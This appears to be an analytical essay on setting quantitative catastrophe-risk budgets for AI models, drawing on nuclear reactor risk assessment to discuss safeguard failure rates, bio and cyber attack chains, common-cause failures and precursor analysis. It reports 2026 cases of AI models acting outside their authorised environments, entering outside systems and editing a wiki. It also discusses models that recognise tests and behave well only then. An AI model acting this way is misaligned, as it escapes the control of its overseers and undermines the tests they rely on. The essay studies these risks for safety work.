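| Event | Is it well defined? | Does it come before most harm? | Are there component data? | Can analysts estimate the harm that follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail for a capable malicious user | Only with agreed definitions of an attempt and of harmful help | Yes, for misuse of hosted models | Yes, from tests of filters and monitoring | Roughly, for some attacks |
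| Someone steals the weights | Yes, but the theft may go unnoticed | No | Partly, from security tests | Only for a known type of thief |
| A model acts outside its authorised environment | Only if the developer has recorded what it authorised | Yes, for most losses of control | Partly, from tests of isolation | Not yet |
| A model crosses a capability threshold | Yes, if a test defines it | Yes, for much misuse | No, because nothing has failed | No, because it is not an accident |

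Safeguard failure is the best candidate for a measurable event in misuse cases. A developer could define it as an occasion when someone who intends mass harm, and has the training to act on good advice, gets help that the safeguards should have blocked. This measure does not cover models with open or stolen weights, since whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards. The developer can test its filters much as an engineer tests valves, but attackers look for new ways to get past the filters. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models show a single attack path against a fixed defence.

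For an AI model, the equivalent of a reactor's containment is everything that can still stop an attacker after the model's safeguards have failed. The attacker has to get past suppliers' checks, succeed at difficult laboratory work and avoid the police, and health services may then stop an outbreak. A reactor operator owns both the core and the containment, but an AI developer controls only the model's safeguards. Another company's model could weaken the remaining barriers without the developer knowing.

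Theft of the weights is easier to define but harder to predict. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-level scale of attackers that runs from hobby hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A developer can test its defences against the lower levels. But a government's decision to mount a top-level operation in a given year is political, and data on locks and passwords cannot predict it. The harm also depends on the thief, because a state that wants to save its companies the cost of training is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a terrorist group. A developer would therefore need a separate target for each type of attacker. Theft simultaneously removes the filters, the monitoring and the option of withdrawing the model, so it resembles a reactor accident that bypasses the containment.

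For loss of control, the nearest counterpart of core damage is a model acting outside its authorised environment. The definition has to cover what the model is allowed to do as well as what it can connect to. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) by Anthropic, Claude's developer. A definition based only on network boundaries would have missed the case. Even a good definition would miss a model that sabotaged code it was allowed to write.

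A developer can test isolation and access controls as components, but cannot test the model's own choices that way. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an analyst can diagram a power grid's generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network does not divide into parts this way. The paper compares modelling a neural network to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

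There is also no good estimate of how often a breakout would end in catastrophe. If we invent a figure of 1 in 1,000, a model allotted a 1-in-a-million annual risk of catastrophe from loss of control could break out once in 1,000 model-years.

A capability threshold is not an event, so it has no frequency to limit. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats a model with dangerous biological abilities as the hazard and the release of a biological agent as the event. Such abilities are more like the amount of radioactive material in a reactor core, which can make an accident worse but is not itself an accident. Capability tests are still useful for later steps in the chain from failure to catastrophe, because greater ability raises the probability that a safeguard failure leads to harm.

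### A target for safeguard failures

Suppose that 100 people a year make a serious attempt to misuse the imaginary model for a biological attack, and that one safeguard failure in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe. Both figures are invented. The model's biological share of 2.5 in a million then sets a limit on how often its safeguards may fail:

100 attempts × probability of failure × 0.001 = 0.0000025 catastrophes per year

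probability of failure = 0.000025

The safeguards may fail in at most 2.5 of every 100,000 attempts. At 100 attempts a year, that is one failure in 400 years.

The result depends heavily on the second input. If the invented one in 1,000 is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the target moves just as far:

| Probability of catastrophe after a failure | Permitted failures | Average time between failures |
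|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.5 in 10 million attempts | 40,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 in 100,000 attempts | 400 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 in 1,000 attempts | 4 years |

A developer might be able to measure a failure rate of 2.5 in 1,000 by direct testing, but 2.5 in 10 million is far too low for any ordinary test programme to measure. The same safeguards could therefore pass or fail depending on a number that describes the outside world.

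Japan's reactor panel also divided by a conditional probability, but with less room for error. The inferred probability of death after a containment failure was about 0.1. Because no probability can exceed 1, that figure could be too low by a factor of ten at most, whereas the invented figure for AI could be too low by a factor of 1,000.

The number of attempts is also uncertain, because people who plan mass murder hide their plans. If there were 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, the target would tighten to 2.5 in a million.

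An attempt must also cover one person's whole campaign. If an attacker can try 1,000 times and each try has an independent chance of success, the safeguards must fail in no more than about one try in 40 million. A developer that counted each question as a separate attempt could report a low failure rate even if a persistent attacker usually succeeded. Limits on repeated tries, such as closing suspicious accounts, could therefore matter as much as a better filter.

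### What published models suggest about biological attacks

The most useful evidence on the second input comes from Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, modelled individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model has six inputs:

- how many people there are in each of three groups, such as biologists with a doctorate and people with a science degree
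- what share of each group could make the virus
- what share the authorities or other obstacles would stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti used past cases, comparisons with other rare crimes, interviews and a forecasting survey to estimate the present risk of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent per year. He estimated that the risk would rise to about 1 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 13 per cent, if AI crossed two defined thresholds, one for coaching in the laboratory and one for help with planning, and nobody added safeguards. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

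An increase in annual risk from 0.15 to 1 per cent adds 8,500 in a million, 85 times the invented ceiling for all frontier AI. Safeguards and other defences would have to remove almost 99 per cent of the added risk to bring it down to the ceiling, and even then none of the budget would be left for any other harm.

Righetti's central figures also give a rough check on the invented one in 1,000. With AI help at the threshold level, about 11 per cent of science graduates could make the virus, and an attack would have a 20 per cent chance of growing into an epidemic. Suppose that the authorities stop half of those who try:

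0.11 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.011

That is about one in 100, ten times the invented figure, and it would tighten the safeguard target to about 2.5 in a million attempts. Righetti estimates that about 1 per cent of the much larger group outside both sets of graduates could make the virus, and the same calculation gives one in 1,000. The target therefore depends on who the attackers are. A developer that let only vetted biologists use a model would face fewer attempts, but each safeguard failure could be more dangerous.

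The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a similar pattern. Its median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent per year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained certain abilities. This agreement is weaker evidence because the institute also helped run Righetti's survey. The experts were also poor judges of AI progress. Most expected those abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a group of top virologists on a troubleshooting test.

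Other biological models have the same basic structure. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, divide an attack into research, procurement, building and deployment, and aim for a score comparable to the expected casualties per incident. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also multiplies the probabilities of successive stages. According to the paper, estimates for biology rely on expert judgement because there is so little historical data, whereas cybersecurity experts have decades of records on software flaws and breaches.

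### Chains for cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, from the research group SaferAI and other institutions, built nine cyber risk models. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates a year's expected losses in dollars:

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They estimated the probability of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. For each attack, they chose the tactics it needs, such as gaining access or moving through a network, and multiplied together the probabilities that each tactic succeeds if the one before it did.

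The researchers first estimated the risk without AI from incident data, case studies and expert review. They then asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks in Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. For one ransomware scenario, nine experts answered separately, discussed their reasons and answered again. Since this takes weeks or months, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts for the other scenarios. They then combined the estimates in many random draws to give a range for each scenario's total risk.

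The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The fall is also partly an artefact of the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some very high values and lowered the mean. In the one scenario where a comparison was possible, their probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

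Their chain would still fit into a risk budget. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so their models start after the safeguards have failed. A developer could add its own estimate of how likely the safeguards are to fail at the start of the chain. It would also have to replace expected losses in dollars with the probability of a catastrophe, because a thousand small thefts can cost as much as one attack on a power grid.

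An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), estimated the probability of a single link, an attacker successfully creating malware. It put that probability at 25 per cent without AI and found that the models of the time raised it slightly.

The rarest and most damaging attacks are closer to what a catastrophe budget covers. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models self-spreading programs that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. It identifies the main obstacle for attackers as developing "elite exploits", which break into widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. In a small survey of experts and forecasters, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop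 such exploits. The respondents disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would help most.

### Breadth without precise numbers

Risk models built around single scenarios omit any route to catastrophe that nobody has modeled. For this reason, participants in the 22-expert workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper saw many current estimates as lower bounds. A lower bound can show that an AI model exceeds its risk budget, but not that it stays within it.

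Wisakanto and colleagues try to cover more of the possible harms. In their framework, an assessor considers a model's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each one, the assessor asks what would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be and the others stayed the same. The assessor then traces paths between the model and harm, working both forward from the model and backward from the harm, and gives each path a band for likelihood and another for severity. These bands are often an order of magnitude wide. A workbook combines them into a report card and records the assumptions.

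Wide bands suit the evidence better than a single precise probability, but they are harder to compare with a budget. A model with a biological share of 2.5 in a million would clearly pass if its estimate fell between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. If the estimate fell between one in a million and one in 100,000, it would be unclear whether the model passed, because the limit lies inside that band.

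Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of a risk's size but the same safeguard reduces it most in all of them, a developer can still choose that safeguard, though a risk budget also requires an estimate of the size.

### When one cause defeats several layers

Suppose the imaginary model has three layers of protection. The developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, a filter checks its answers, and staff review suspicious accounts. If each layer misses one attempt in 100 and the misses are independent, all three miss only one in a million:

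0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That would be 25 times better than the target of 2.5 in 100,000. But the developer may have overlooked a type of dangerous request when it wrote the rules that all three layers follow. Suppose that such gaps account for a tenth of each layer's misses:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

All three layers now fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, which is 40 times the target. A fourth layer based on the same rules would make almost no difference. The layers would meet the target only if shared causes accounted for at most about 0.24 per cent of each layer's misses.

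Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common-cause failure. Reactor assessments often represent it with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its partners. Engineers can estimate this factor from records of pumps and generators that failed together. AI developers have few such records, so they would have to search for shared causes directly, as aircraft engineers do. For example, if two filters are built on the same model, replacing one with a cheaper filter from another company might add more protection than improving the one already there.

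The same problem affects the attacker's side of the chain. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is "rarely justified", because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling the dependencies soon becomes laborious, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

Ignoring correlations between steps can make a risk estimate far too low. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and analysts think a new model is equally likely to give attackers a 30 per cent chance of success at every step or a 70 per cent chance at every step. The average chance per step is 50 per cent, and multiplying ten of those gives about one in 1,000. But the attack succeeds about 28 times in 1,000 if the chance is 70 per cent at every step, and almost never if it is 30 per cent. The average of the two cases is about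 14 in 1,000, or about 14 times the simple product.

Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem. They tie the steps of an attack to the same measures of AI ability, and they take all the inputs for each random draw from one expert, so that an optimist's estimates are not mixed with a pessimist's.

### How the nuclear industry learns from near misses

Reactors almost never suffer core damage, so the NRC studies events that could have led to it. It set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The programme's main purpose, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), is to estimate the risk from all operating plants over a period, rather than from any one plant.

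Analysts start from what failed, then use the plant's risk assessment to calculate how likely core damage was, given the equipment that still worked. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of grid power, the result is a conditional core damage probability. If equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if either figure is at least one in a million. A "significant" precursor reaches at least one in 1,000, as the NRC found in 2002 at Davis-Besse, where several degraded conditions coincided.

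For disturbances, the threshold can be higher than one in a million, because the event must also be at least as serious as a standard loss of cooling at the same plant. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford reactor. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, gives a 6 in a million conditional probability of core damage for the fire. Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

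Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts dismissed 141 after a first look, studied the other 24 and found nine precursors. An inspection revealed a tenth, for which no plant had filed an event report. Two of the ten came from one failed diesel generator at Susquehanna, which the programme counted once for each of the site's two reactors.

The number of precursors is a poor measure of risk on its own. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. Tracking precursors also exposes weaknesses before they cause an accident. Diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in three years, equalling the programme's record, although Hunter found no statistically significant trend over the decade.

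The method depends on plants reporting their failures, a known number of reactor-years, and a risk assessment that can estimate the probability that a failure leads to core damage.

### Whether the 2026 incidents can serve as precursors

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had entered outside systems, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic added a fourth case in September. According to Anthropic, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. They also ran without the cyber safeguards that released models have, as is standard in such tests.

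These are real failures of the kind that a target for unauthorised action would cover, but they are hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three cases but missed a fourth. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others. Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, and neither is a rate per model-year.

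The test conditions also differ from those after release, because the models' task was to attack computer systems and the models' usual safeguards were off. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a released model would break out during ordinary work, such as helping an accountant. They are more relevant to the budget for training and internal use, which covers such tests.

The first three cases also shared a cause, a misconfiguration in another company's test environment, so, as at Susquehanna, they are closer to one fault counted three times than to three independent failures.

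A precursor analysis would also have to weigh each incident by how close it came to a catastrophe. In the invented allocation, a developer may use 5 in a million per year for training and internal use. If all four incidents fell in one year and each had an invented one in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, they would use 4,000 in a million, or 800 times that allowance. To fit within it, the average chance would have to be about one in 800,000. That is believable for models in a security exercise, since an attack that kills at least 1,000 people would require much more than entry to a company's network. But an analyst would need an event tree of what could have happened next to demonstrate it, including what the models could reach and who would have noticed.

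Public records are too uneven to fill the gap. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database from a group that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on recent models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how safe its models are. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, because the case resembled ones it had already shared. A precursor programme needs these repeat cases to estimate how often a type of event happens. OpenAI has since called for standards on when and how to share such incidents.

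Classification also varies. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classifies OpenAI's containment failures as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because they had caused no direct harm. A count of incidents would leave them out, even though a near miss is by definition an event without the final harm. Aviation, healthcare and industry record near misses alongside accidents, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

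For now, the 2026 cases are better evidence about causes than about frequencies. Developers can use them to see which barriers failed together and to refute a claim that breakouts almost never happen. To estimate a rate, we would need each report to include how long the models had been running, what access and safeguards they had, and which barriers still held. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four cases, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. With this access, METR could reconstruct the remaining barriers, which is the part of a precursor analysis that outsiders cannot do from public reports.

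## Estimating the risk and carrying its uncertainty

The imaginary model has a budget of 5 in a million per year for all kinds of catastrophe. Nobody can observe a risk that small, so its developer has to compare the budget with an estimate. Two careful analysts could easily produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Even if the developer knew that its safeguards fail in exactly 2.5 of every 100,000 serious attempts at misuse, it couldn't say whether any of next year's attempts would succeed. Research can't remove this chance variation. The developer also doesn't know the failure rate, which might be 2.5 in 100,000 or ten times higher, but better evidence could narrow that range.

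成川 (Narukawa, 2025), in *国内事業者PRAにみる原子力リスク評価の現状とその特徴*, a talk on the risk assessments of Japanese reactor operators, follows an NRC guide in dividing lack of knowledge into three kinds:

- Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers that go into a calculation, such as how often a pump fails to start. Analysts give each number a range and work out the range of the result.
- Model uncertainty concerns how the calculation represents an accident, such as whether two pumps fail independently. Analysts can repeat the calculation with different assumptions.
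- Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the analysis leaves out. Analysts can search for omissions and keep a safety margin, but they cannot calculate the effect of a cause that nobody has thought of.

A published range may cover only parameter uncertainty. For accidents that start inside Japanese reactors, this alone spreads the estimated core damage frequency (CDF) over about a factor of ten. The spread is wider for earthquakes and tsunamis because their frequency is so uncertain. Changes to the model can matter just as much. Narukawa reports cases in which estimates rose at least tenfold as analysts improved their models, for example by including events they had previously left out. For the Ikata 3 reactor, the changes included a new way to estimate human error.

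An AI developer that quoted a range based only on its test results would have the same problem. The range would show how precisely it had measured its filters, but not whether it had correctly understood how an attack would work.

### Why Japan compares the mean

An analyst with a range of possible frequencies needs a single number to compare with a target, and Japan's 2006 panel chose the mean. According to Narukawa, the panel noted that a maximum or 95th percentile would be cautious but could lie far from the centre of the range. The mean is more cautious than the median and partly reflects extreme values. The NRC also uses the mean, because it fits the agency's cost-benefit analyses and is the correct figure to compare with death rates.

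A simple case shows why it is the correct figure. Suppose analysts think there is a 90 per cent chance that a model's risk is 1 in a million per year, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 50 in a million. Given what they know, the probability of a catastrophe next year is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 in a million

The median is 1 in a million, which is well within the budget. But anyone betting on whether a catastrophe will happen should use the mean, which is 5.9 in a million.

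Means can also be added, so a regulator can sum the mean risks of 12 models and compare the total with a ceiling. Adding their 95th percentiles would usually overstate the total, because the models are unlikely to all be near the top of their ranges.

For a lognormal distribution, the mean depends on the median and the error factor, which is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median:

σ = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

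mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the risk. The table applies this to a model with a median estimate of 1 in a million and a budget of 5 in a million. All the figures are invented.

| Error factor | Mean, per million | 95th percentile, per million | Chance that the true risk exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 3 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 10 | 13% |
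| 19 | 5.0 | 19 | 18% |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 28% |

With an error factor of 10, the model passes comfortably. It exceeds its budget tenfold if the error factor is 100, even though the median is the same and the model's true risk is still more likely than not to be within the budget. The model passes only if the error factor is below about 19. A developer could therefore bring a failing model within its budget by learning more about it, without making it safer, provided the new evidence did not raise the median.

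The developer might object that the mean now depends mostly on guesswork. With an error factor of 100, the highest 5 per cent of possible values account for about 88 per cent of the mean, and analysts know least about those values. A lognormal curve is also only a convenient assumption, and another curve with the same median and 95th percentile could have a very different mean.

A percentile avoids some of this dependence, but it can miss a small chance of a very large risk, which a catastrophe budget is meant to catch. If analysts are 96 per cent sure that the risk is 1 in a million and think there is a 4 per cent chance that it is 1 in 1,000, the 95th percentile is 1 in a million and the model passes, although the mean is about 41 in a million, eight times the budget. The mean is the better test for AI, but a regulator should also see the range, because a mean of 5 in a million could come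 from solid evidence of a moderate risk or from a small chance of a very large one.

### What a clean test record can prove

The safeguard target in the worked example was a failure rate of no more than 2.5 in 100,000 serious attempts. Suppose the developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of that clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs enough tests to bring this probability down to 5 per cent:

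n ≈ 3 ÷ p = 3 ÷ 0.000025 = 120,000

Running 10,000 tests without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 12 times the target. If one test failed, the developer would need about 190,000 tests in total to support the claim that the rate is below the target.

These numbers are hard to reach because each test has to imitate an attacker's whole campaign. If each test took a skilled tester a week, 120,000 tests would take one tester about 2,300 years. Waiting for that many real attacks would take 1,200 years at the hypothetical rate of 100 a year, and most attacks might go undetected. Automated attackers could run far more tests, but those tests would show only how well the safeguards resist automated attackers.

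A safeguard that just meets the target would also be likely to fail such a programme. At a failure rate of 2.5 in 100,000, it would average three failures in 120,000 tests and have only a 5 per cent chance of none. Its true failure rate would have to be a tenth of the target to give it a 74 per cent chance of no failures.

A budget based on the mean is less demanding than one that requires 95 per cent confidence. If an analyst starts by assuming that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, 40,000 tests without a failure bring the mean estimate down to 2.5 in 100,000. A different starting assumption would give a different mean, so the developer should state the assumption it used.

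Reactor engineers avoid such large test programmes by testing components separately. An AI developer could try the same approach. If three layers of protection failed independently, each could miss one attempt in 34 and together they would still meet the target. About 100 tests of each layer without a miss would then support the claim, instead of 120,000 tests of the whole system. Nearly all of that reduction comes from assuming independence, and a gap in the rules shared by all three layers would make that assumption false.

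### Why AI tests prove less than their number suggests

The formula assumes that each test gives new information. AI developers often produce many tests by varying a smaller set of prompts or attack methods. Suppose a developer makes 400 variations on each of 300 attacks, for 120,000 tests. If all variations on an attack succeed or fail together, the developer has only 300 independent tests, and seeing no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

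The tests also have to resemble what real attackers will do. If 1 in 1,000 serious attackers finds a new method that always works, and none of the tests includes it, the true failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, which is 40 times the target. Further tests of the known methods would never reveal the problem.

An AI system's probability of failure can also change as the system finds and exploits weaknesses its designers did not anticipate. Wisakanto and colleagues call this a "time-varying failure surface" and conclude that standard calculations of the time between failures are not enough. Updates can change the failure rate too, so a developer that updates its model every month would have to repeat its tests each time or show why the old ones still apply.

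Some models can recognise a test from signs such as an artificial scenario or a made-up company. This matters most for loss of control, where the tests are meant to show what the model would choose to do. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do in real use. If 120,000 tests produce no failures, only 12,000 of them are evidence about real use. At best, they support a claim that the failure rate is below 2.5 in 10,000. The developer also can't easily identify those 12,000, because a model may recognise a test without revealing it.

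Tests can also overstate the risk in use. The Claude models that entered real organisations' systems in 2026 had been told they were in a simulation, and might have acted more carefully if they had believed the targets were real. Running more tests of the same kind would not show whether the results overstate or understate the risk.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. The full probability has to include the possibility that it isn't:

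P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In the paper's example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

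The same correction could decide whether the imaginary AI model passes. Take the mean estimate of 2.7 in a million and suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis is unsound, in which case the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000:

2.7 × 0.99 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 12.7 in a million

The model is now at two and a half times its budget. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, but it isn't far-fetched. Righetti's estimates imply 8,500 in a million per year for AI without safeguards, which is about 700 in a million for each of the 12 deployed models in the invented allocation.

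A 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw may be an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. People also make simple arithmetic errors even when lives depend on the result, since hospital studies imply that about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a dosing error. Nuclear risk analysis contains errors too, such as the printed target for boiling waste that was ten times looser than its inputs implied.

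To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues split an argument into its background theory, the model based on that theory, and the calculation:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

For an AI system, the theory might be that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use, and the model might be a particular chain from a safeguard failure to an attack. If analysts are 99 per cent sure of the theory, 95 per cent sure of the model and 99 per cent sure of the arithmetic, there is about a 7 per cent chance that at least one of them is wrong. If the risk given such a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the invented figure, this adds about 70 in a million, or 14 times the budget.

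Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw in a risk estimate can, in general, just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but if the estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Correcting for possible flaws therefore matters much more for an estimate that a model is safe than for one that it is dangerous. If the estimated risk is 10 per cent, the correction may change it only to 10.001 per cent.

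A second, independent argument can reduce the chance of error. Ord and colleagues give this reply to another objection, that no model could pass because no analysis can rule out its own error. If two analyses each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. In the AI example, the contribution from flawed analysis falls from 10 to 0.1 in a million, and the model passes at 2.8 in a million. Two teams that relied on the same tests or experts would gain much less.

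The argument also limits how much a very small risk estimate can mean. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would still be 10⁻¹². The collider may well be perfectly safe, but confidence in its safety depends on how reliable the physics is, so an estimate of 10⁻³⁰ would justify the same confidence as one of 10⁻⁴⁰.

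### Eleven Japanese reactors and 26 American ones

Reactor risk assessment draws on decades of component data and published standards, so it is a good test of how far similar analyses can differ. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates of CDF for pressurised-water reactors in Japan and the United States. The comparison covers only accidents that start inside a plant while it is running, and excludes internal flooding where possible. The figures below are in millionths per reactor-year.

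| Reactors | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Japanese, older generation | 0.75 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 26 American, same generation | 3.9 | 24 | 56 |
| 18 American, newer designs | 0.017 | 0.34 | 1.2 |

Some of the older Japanese reactors have estimates as low as those for new American designs.

The American figures in the second row are inconsistent. The paper's list of the 26 reactors gives an average of about 18 in a million, its summary gives 24, and the conference slides by Narukawa and colleagues give 38. The list also includes two reactors at Comanche Peak in Texas with an estimate of 1.2 in a million, below the stated minimum. The Japanese average is 7 to 15 times lower than the American one, depending on which American average is right.

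Narukawa and colleagues found several partial explanations for why American risk estimates tend to be higher than Japanese ones. Japanese data show lower failure rates for some important equipment, including emergency diesel generators and several types of pump, with about a tenfold difference for some items. Loss of electrical power contributes heavily to the American estimates, but many American plants would still have higher totals without it. The American assessments are mostly older, though the estimates show no clear trend with age.

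Better equipment could account for part of the gap. Since Fukushima, Japanese operators have added backup safety facilities, which roughly halve CDF according to an earlier assessment, and the other equipment required by the new rules has a similar effect. If those effects multiply, they could explain a factor of about four in the sevenfold gap, although Narukawa and colleagues stress that no single factor explains all of it. Automatic switching of the emergency cooling supply also helps explain why some Japanese plants have lower estimates than others, but several American plants have it too.

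The change in the estimates over time is harder to explain by better equipment. Many Japanese reactors now have higher estimates than in 2004, even though operators have since added protection, while American estimates have tended to fall since the 1990s. Narukawa and colleagues infer that the early Japanese assessments may have used data and assumptions that were hard to defend, and link this to what the risk analyst George Apostolakis called Japan's "10⁻⁶ culture". Zheng and colleagues warn that a strict target could also lead operators, knowingly or not, to tailor their results to it.

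Public documents do not show how much of the gap is real. Narukawa and colleagues could not examine in detail how human error, maintenance or common-cause failures were treated, and did not recalculate any plant's risk with the other country's data. A regulator could ask for that kind of recalculation before comparing two AI developers. If the developers' methods gave risk estimates that differed by a factor of ten for similar models, one could run ten models within a budget that the other would use up on one.

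### Fukushima as a test of the numbers

The safety review of Shimane's Unit 1 reactor gave a mean estimate of 1.8 in 100 million per year, or one core-damage accident in about 55 million years. If the distribution is lognormal with the reported error factor, the 95th percentile would be one in 18 million. The review compared the mean with international targets of 1 in 10,000 for existing reactors and 1 in 100,000 for new ones, and concluded that the plant's safety was assured.

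The estimate excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, and the error factor covered only uncertainty in the data. The estimate used operating records up to March 2011, when a tsunami disabled Fukushima Daiichi. The largest share of the estimated risk, about 53 per cent, came from accidents in which the plant loses all its alternating-current power and its batteries then run down. The analysts had therefore identified loss of power as the main danger, but had left out earthquakes and tsunamis, which could make it far more likely. These events are also more likely than internal faults to make the containment fail once the core is damaged, according to Narukawa.

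Siu, Compton and colleagues (2016) write in *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* that many analysts around the world had concentrated on internal events, and that analysts generally discounted external floods before Fukushima. Analysts did so despite floods at Blayais in France in 1999 and Madras in India in 2004.

Japan's power reactors had run for roughly 1,500 reactor-years by March 2011. If every reactor had exactly met the CDF target of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of damaged cores would have been:

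1,500 × 0.0001 = 0.15

Three cores melted, 20 times the number expected if the reactors had met the target. If core-damage accidents were independent, the chance of three or more at reactors that met the target would have been about 1 in 2,000, so the meltdowns would be strong evidence that these reactors did not meet it.

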